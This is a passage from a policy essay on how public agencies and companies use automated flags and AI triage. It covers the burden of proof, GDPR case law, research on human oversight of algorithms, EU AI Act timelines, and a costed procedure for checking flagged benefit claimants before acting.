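The presumption was only one of the causes. The Court of Appeal's main criticism was that the Post Office had breached its existing duties to investigate properly and to disclose what it knew about Horizon's faults. A prosecutor willing to hide an error log might also have signed a misleading certificate under section 69. Still, if the Post Office had been required to prove that Horizon was reliable, its records would have been part of the case from the beginning, and defendants would not have had to guess which ones to ask for.

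The barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers have proposed that a party relying on a computer system should first disclose the system's known faults, its security audits and how it handles errors. The party would have to prove the system reliable only if those documents gave reason for doubt. This would avoid a full inquiry into every text message or car-park ticket. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on reforming the presumption that computers operate correctly, asking in particular how to separate routine digital records from evidence that software generates.

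The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 quashed hundreds of the convictions at once in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, so the people convicted did not have to appeal individually. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen money.

### Automated decisions under European data protection law

European law regulates how the decision is made rather than what evidence the agency needs. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. A benefits agency would normally need authorisation by law.

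An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having one body calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union largely closed this loophole in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the bank had made the decision.

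The court held in December 2023 that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could be left without an explanation from either organisation, since the bank might not know how SCHUFA had reached the score, and SCHUFA would have no duty to explain a decision it had not made. State governments and the Department of Homeland Security similarly disclaim responsibility for SAVE flags. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it.

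Another judgment, in February 2025, concerned what a person can find out about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, and the customer wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her.

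The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the company had actually used her data to reach its result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. The company might meet this requirement by telling her how a change in her details would have altered the outcome, for example that she would have passed if her address history had been two years longer. She could then check whether that entry was correct. If the company believed an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it had to give the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The company could not simply refuse, as the Dutch government had in defending SyRI.

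An explanation of this kind helps most when the data are wrong. If every entry is accurate but the model treats a short address history as a warning sign, the customer learns why she was refused but has nothing to correct. She would have to challenge the use of that factor, which is much more work for a €10 phone contract.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows fully automated decisions in more cases than the UK's previous version of GDPR Article 22 did, but keeps people's rights to be informed, obtain human intervention and challenge the decision. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording the EU's version to make clear that a company can automate a contract decision even if a person could have made it.

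### Who must show what, and when

| Rule | What the agency or company must show | When | Must the person act first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Goldberg* | Its reasons for ending welfare, with evidence at a hearing | Before payments stop | Yes, by taking up the hearing |
| *Mathews* | That its procedure is adequate for the stakes, the risk of error and the cost | When someone sues, often after the loss | Yes |
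| Computer Matching Act | That it has confirmed the specific facts behind the match | Before adverse action | No, except to contest the findings |
| English-test cases | That the applicant probably cheated | At an appeal, after the visa decision | Yes |
| English presumption about computers | Nothing about the computer, until the defence raises evidence of a fault | At trial | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | That an exception permits the automated decision and that safeguards exist | Before the decision | No |
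| GDPR, right of access | How it used the person's data to reach the result | After a request | Yes |

The last column matters most to people who never answer, because a right to a hearing, an appeal or an explanation does not help them. The Computer Matching Act could protect some of them even if they never learn they were under suspicion, because the agency must look for a mistake before treating their silence as an answer.

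Article 22 of the GDPR also applies without a complaint, but it regulates how an organisation makes decisions and does not require the organisation to confirm each fact. An agency with a proper legal basis and adequate safeguards could still act on an out-of-date record. Other parts of the regulation require accurate data, though the person affected is often the first to notice an error.

The Computer Matching Act's weakness is its limited scope. Suppose a state checks a naturalised citizen in SAVE twice, once because she has applied for food assistance and once because she is on the voter roll. If the plaintiffs are right about the Act, the state has to verify the first result before it refuses her food assistance. The department's standard agreement requires the state to ask her for proof of citizenship in response to the second result.

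## Human review and AI triage

Many agencies that use automated flags promise that a person will make the final decision. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions made this promise about its benefits model. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts only decisions made without human involvement.

Human review relieves a flagged person of the burden only if the reviewer finds the error before the person is contacted. Elena, the hypothetical Texan, is still listed as a noncitizen in her Social Security record. A reviewer who checks only that record will see the code that triggered the flag and agree with it. If the reviewer can also open her immigration file, they will find her naturalisation, and she will never get a letter.

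### How reviewers treat a machine's advice

The usual worry about human review is automation bias, the tendency to follow a computer's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for it in three experiments. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and were told that the prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

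The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether a person or an algorithm had made it. This is called selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, conducted with 1,345 civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case that alertness may fade.

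*‘Just like I thought’* found that Dutch police officers using a mock predictive policing system followed its recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Adding explanations made no difference to their trust.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well. About a third chose unaided. The others got advice from either a "generic" AI system, which used the applicants' sex and nationality, or a "fair" one, which did not.

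Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants followed the two systems equally often, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on the generic one could lead to discrimination. Unaided participants favoured women, while those using the generic system, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women.

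However, even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice. They took on some of its bias but earned no more than people who chose without its advice.

In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to overrule the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Hiring and lending differ from public administration, but a benefits reviewer whose manager counts savings faces much the same conflict between the employer's interests and fairness.

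### Whether oversight rules protect anyone

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and guidance documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, some require that officials keep their discretion, and the strictest require "meaningful" human review. Green found that few of these documents cited evidence that people could provide effective oversight, and that most research suggested they could not.

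Green's second objection is that such rules can do harm. A legislature that would reject an unreliable algorithm may accept it if promised that a caseworker will check the results. When the algorithm is wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker. Green would instead require an agency to justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before using it.

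The best reply comes from a randomised trial in child protection, *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), which covered 4,681 reports of possible abuse or neglect in one US county. Teams of about five social workers there decide which families to investigate. For a random set of reports, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the child's risk of removal into foster care. They did not have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

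Children in that group later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than the others, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers did not simply investigate the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on the new allegation and on changes at home, which the algorithm did not consider. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better with the score than the algorithm would have alone.

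The trial measured harm to children, so it provides less evidence about families who were investigated needlessly. It also tested a team deciding whether to become suspicious, which may be easier than persuading an official to drop a suspicion that a computer has already raised. But it is the kind of evidence Green asks for, and it supports oversight when workers, like those in the trial, have their own information, full authority to disagree and colleagues to argue with. Many agencies do not provide these conditions.

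*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) cites studies in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too much on automated advice, while accountability for their decisions reduced that reliance. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, TechDispatch (2025), asks organisations to give reviewers enough time and training, and not to make them the fallback when a system fails. By that standard, the judicial officers in West Bengal, with under four minutes a case, had little chance of reviewing cases properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a matter of organising the work first and designing the screen second. It describes judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then gradually returned to their earlier habits, so an early test may not show how reviewers will behave years later.

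*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a comparison of six systems, judges whether oversight is real by how often reviewers reject the computer's recommendations. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many flags are wrong. If 30% of flags are wrong and reviewers reject 5% of all flags, they miss at least five in six of the wrong ones. If only 5% are wrong, the same rejection rate could mean that reviewers catch every error. To find out, an agency has to investigate a random sample of flags thoroughly or mix in some cases whose answers it already knows. The second method would also give reviewers the feedback that the professionals in Gaudeul's study wanted.

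### AI triage in benefits and immigration

Language models can now help reviewers by summarising case files. In a pilot that the UK Home Office evaluated in 2025, a model summarised asylum interviews and saved caseworkers about 23 minutes each time. But 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the department removed them from the trial. Caseworkers can catch such errors by reading the whole transcript, but they then lose most of the time saved. If they read only the summary, they may never learn that it omitted the sentence explaining a discrepancy.

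The Home Office also uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC). The department explained that the tool applies "business rules", which include or exclude records that meet certain conditions, as quoted by the ICO, the UK's information regulator, in a decision on a freedom of information request. The aim is for staff to spend their time on casework instead of searching for the next case. By that account, IPIC's flags are rule-based, although news reports call it AI.

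According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, a Home Office AI tool recommends migrants for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. The campaign group spent a year making information requests before it received details of the tool. The tool has been in use since 2019–20, and about 41,000 people are subject to removal action, according to Eastern Eye's *AI tool used by Home Office for immigration decisions raises concerns* (2024).

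In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool related to electronic monitoring. *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review, and do not learn enough to challenge them. According to Computer Weekly, the complaint also claims that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny.

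A review screen can nudge officials toward accepting recommendations simply by making rejection slower. Suppose an official can accept a recommendation with one click, but rejecting it means spending five minutes typing a reason. If the official handles 60 cases a day and half the recommendations are wrong, rejecting the wrong ones would take two and a half hours of typing. A fairer screen would ask for a reason for either decision.

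Outsiders often cannot tell whether anyone reviews a flag. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, challenged another Home Office tool, which screens couples for sham marriages, and asked, among other things, whether a person always looked at a "fail" before it triggered an investigation.

Public registers of algorithms should help, but they may record only what an agency intends. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a register entry for Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers. The entry states that a caseworker has the final say, which the study calls a "comforting but shaky reassurance". It warns that caseworkers may over-rely on Avola because the tool seems only to apply the law, without the biases people expect of a system that learns from data.

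### What AI changes for the flagged person

AI reduces what an agency spends to flag someone, but not the work that person must do to respond. Suppose each flag costs an agency $20 in staff time and each correct flag recovers $400. The agency breaks even if 5% of its flags are correct, which means 19 wrong flags for every right one. If AI cuts the cost to $2, the agency breaks even when only 0.5% are correct, which means 199 wrong flags for every right one. If each wrongly flagged person spends three hours replying, the break-even total for these people rises from 57 hours per correct flag to 597.

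AI can also repeat one mistake across every case. If one of 100 caseworkers misunderstands a rule about student income, the mistake affects only that caseworker's files, and a colleague may notice that the results look odd. A model that misapplies the rule does so for every student, and the results look consistent. Robodebt repeated a mistake in this way without AI. A language model could also repeat mistakes in judgments that used to vary between officials, such as whether two accounts of a journey conflict.

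Third, language models now write fluent reasons that may not be the real grounds for a flag. An agency might use one model to score claims and another to write the letters. A claimant could then read that the agency doubts her rent payments, when her score was high mainly because she had recently moved. She would spend a week collecting rent receipts that make no difference.

The agency can test a stated reason by correcting that fact and running the case again. If the flag remains after the agency enters proof of the rent, the reason in the letter was wrong or incomplete. This test is less reliable when several facts are each enough to trigger the flag, so the agency should also try changing them together.

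Explaining an algorithm to reviewers does not necessarily make them better at judging its recommendations, either. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine describe an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even when told how the algorithm worked. The researchers want the EU to make agencies test human oversight.

### Using AI to clear people

The same technology could reduce the work that falls on flagged people by speeding up the kind of file check that Texas left until late and HMRC dropped. A language model can read scanned certificates, match Datta and Dutta as spellings of one name, and find the payslip that explains a gap in someone's earnings. An agency could run these checks on every flag before it wrote to anyone.

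Mistakes in this search would do less harm to eligible people than mistakes in flagging. If the model overlooks Elena's naturalisation record, she gets the letter she would have received anyway. If it mistakes someone else's record for hers and she is ineligible, the agency wrongly clears her, so a clerk should open the document before closing the case. The agency should also use the search only to clear people, because it could easily begin using old files to raise new suspicions, as happened with Social Security's citizenship codes.

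### The EU AI Act and its new dates

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. Agencies must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and must generally tell a person when such a system helps make decisions about them.

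Many systems that assess eligibility for public benefits or examine people at the border are high-risk under the AI Act. The Commission's AI Act Service Desk gives the example of a system that flags benefit applications for a case handler to investigate. The Commission treats this system as high-risk even though a person decides whether there was fraud, because the flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension.

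A tool that summarises medical reports for a benefits decision can be exempt from the main duties, as long as the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* similarly does not treat asylum software as high-risk for highlighting word-for-word differences between a person's two statements, unless it labels them as doubts about credibility. These exemptions rest on the assumption that the official will read beyond the summary or judge the highlighted differences independently, which Green questions. The examples may change, since the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) were not final in May 2026.

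The Act has a larger gap for the flags that have caused the most trouble. The Service Desk notes in one of its border examples that an engine applying fixed rules is not an AI system, although combining it with AI analysis can make the combination high-risk. So the Act probably does not cover income averaging or a plain comparison of two databases, however many people they flag.

The main duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

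| System for public benefits or migration | When the main duties apply |
|---|---|
| First put into service on or after 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Already in service, with a significant change of design after that date | From the change |
| Already in service with a public authority, unchanged | By 2 August 2030 |
| Part of a large EU database, such as the one for visas, and in service before 2 August 2027 | By 31 December 2030 |

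The last date comes from Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the amended text. A city that already scores welfare recipients can continue until August 2030 if it doesn't change the model's design. This gives it a reason not to replace an old model with a better one. Data protection law applies in the meantime.

### Rules in the United States, Britain and Australia

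In April 2025 the US Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess and monitor its effects, train the people who operate it, and offer those affected a human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies can waive these requirements in some cases. The requirements do not bind the states, which maintain the voter rolls and run unemployment insurance.

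UK government departments must publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions about the public, subject to exemptions. Since September 2024, Australian federal agencies have had to name an official accountable for their use of AI and publish a statement about that use. A revised policy in December 2025 added impact assessments for some uses.

These rules and the AI Act mainly govern how an agency tests, supervises and discloses a system. Unlike the US Computer Matching Act, which applies to federal benefits, they do not generally require the agency to confirm the specific fact behind a flag before acting on it. An agency could comply with all of them and still send Elena a letter asking for a certificate it already has.

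### A design for 10,000 flags

An agency could adopt a stricter procedure without waiting for a new law. Suppose it flags 10,000 people, of whom 3,000 are eligible. At the rates in the earlier example, removing everyone who did not prove their eligibility would mean removing 1,800 eligible people. The alternative has five parts:

1. **The agency checks first.** Software searches the agency's files and proposes to clear 2,000 people. A clerk opens the evidence for each and clears 1,870, including 70 who are really ineligible.
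2. **The notice gives reasons and evidence.** The agency contacts the remaining 8,130 people by letter, text and telephone. It tells them which record raised the doubt, shows them what the record contains and lists what would settle the matter. Of the 1,200 eligible people left, 960 reply and clear themselves. To keep the example simple, no ineligible person replies.
3. **The agency does not act on silence alone.** Investigators look for independent evidence about the 7,170 people who have not answered, for example by asking an employer. They act only if they find it.
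4. **Auditors check a random sample.** They reinvestigate 400 of the removals from scratch.
5. **One correction leads to others.** When the agency finds a mistake, it searches for everyone affected by the same cause and corrects their cases without waiting for them to complain.

If the investigators find evidence against 60% of the ineligible people and wrongly find it against 5% of the eligible ones, the results before any audit are as follows.

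| Outcome | Eligible people | Ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared from the agency's files | 1,800 | 70 |
| Cleared after replying | 960 | 0 |
| Silent, and kept for lack of evidence | 228 | 2,772 |
| Removed on independent evidence | 12 | 4,158 |
| Total | 3,000 | 7,000 |

Wrongful removals fall from 1,800 to 12, and most of the eligible people never hear that the agency had doubts about them.

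Suppose nine of the 12 share a cause, such as a payroll firm that entered the wrong year. A random sample of 400 removals has about a 60% chance of including at least one of the nine. Once auditors find one, or one person appeals, the agency can restore all nine. The other three people still have to appeal. If the payroll error had affected 5% of the removals, the sample would contain about 20 such cases and the auditors would almost certainly find it.

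### What the design costs

| Task | Staff hours |
|---|---|
| Confirming 2,000 proposed clearances, at 6 minutes each | 200 |
| Contacting 8,130 people, at 10 minutes each | 1,355 |
| Reading 960 replies, at 20 minutes each | 320 |
| Investigating 7,170 silent cases, at an hour each | 7,170 |
| Auditing 400 removals, at 4 hours each | 1,600 |
| Total | 10,645 |

This is about six people's work for a year, plus the cost of the software. The agency also leaves 2,842 ineligible people in place.

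The early steps take little staff time for each person they protect. The file search and the better notices take 1,875 hours and cut the number of eligible people at risk from 1,800 to 240, which works out to about 1.2 hours per person.

Refusing to treat silence as grounds for removal is much more burdensome. It prevents the removal of another 228 eligible people, but it also keeps 2,772 ineligible ones and takes up two-thirds of the staff time. Even ignoring staff time, it is worthwhile only if removing an eligible person is more than about 12 times as bad as keeping an ineligible one. That seems right when the person would lose rent money for their family or a vote in an imminent election. It is harder to defend when they would lose a small subsidy that the agency could restore with arrears after a phone call.

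An agency that cannot afford the investigations could take a milder step against people who do not answer. It might let voters confirm their eligibility at the polling place, as Wisconsin did with voters it suspected had moved, or give claimants a final warning and then pause their payments until they call.

All of these figures depend on the file search clearing 60% of eligible people. If it cleared only 20%, 2,400 eligible people would get notices instead of 1,200, and about twice as many would not reply. An agency should therefore test the search on a few hundred flags before deciding how many investigators to hire.

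### What it would miss

The file search is likely to work best for people with long, tidy records. The people still flagged after it will more often be those who were born at home, whose names officials have spelled in several ways, or who have recently arrived or changed status. The design reduces the total burden but leaves a larger share of it on the people least able to produce documents. The agency should measure who is still flagged after each step and give them priority for telephone calls and home visits.

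Evidence can also look independent when it is not. If an employer sent the same wrong figure to the tax office and the benefits agency, the two records will match even though both are wrong. Investigators would have to ask for the original payslips or timesheets to find the error. Auditors who use the same databases will repeat the investigators' mistakes.

The audit covers only removals. It would not find the 70 ineligible people whom the clerk cleared, or anyone the system failed to flag, unless the agency sampled those groups too.

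The design also does not help someone who is never threatened with removal but whose application a triage system moves to a slower queue. No adverse action triggers a notice, so an asylum seeker or benefit claimant may wait an extra six months without learning that a computer contributed to the delay. The agency could set a maximum wait for every case and review a random sample from the slow queue. If the sampled cases are no more doubtful than those outside that queue, the triage is delaying applications without any benefit.
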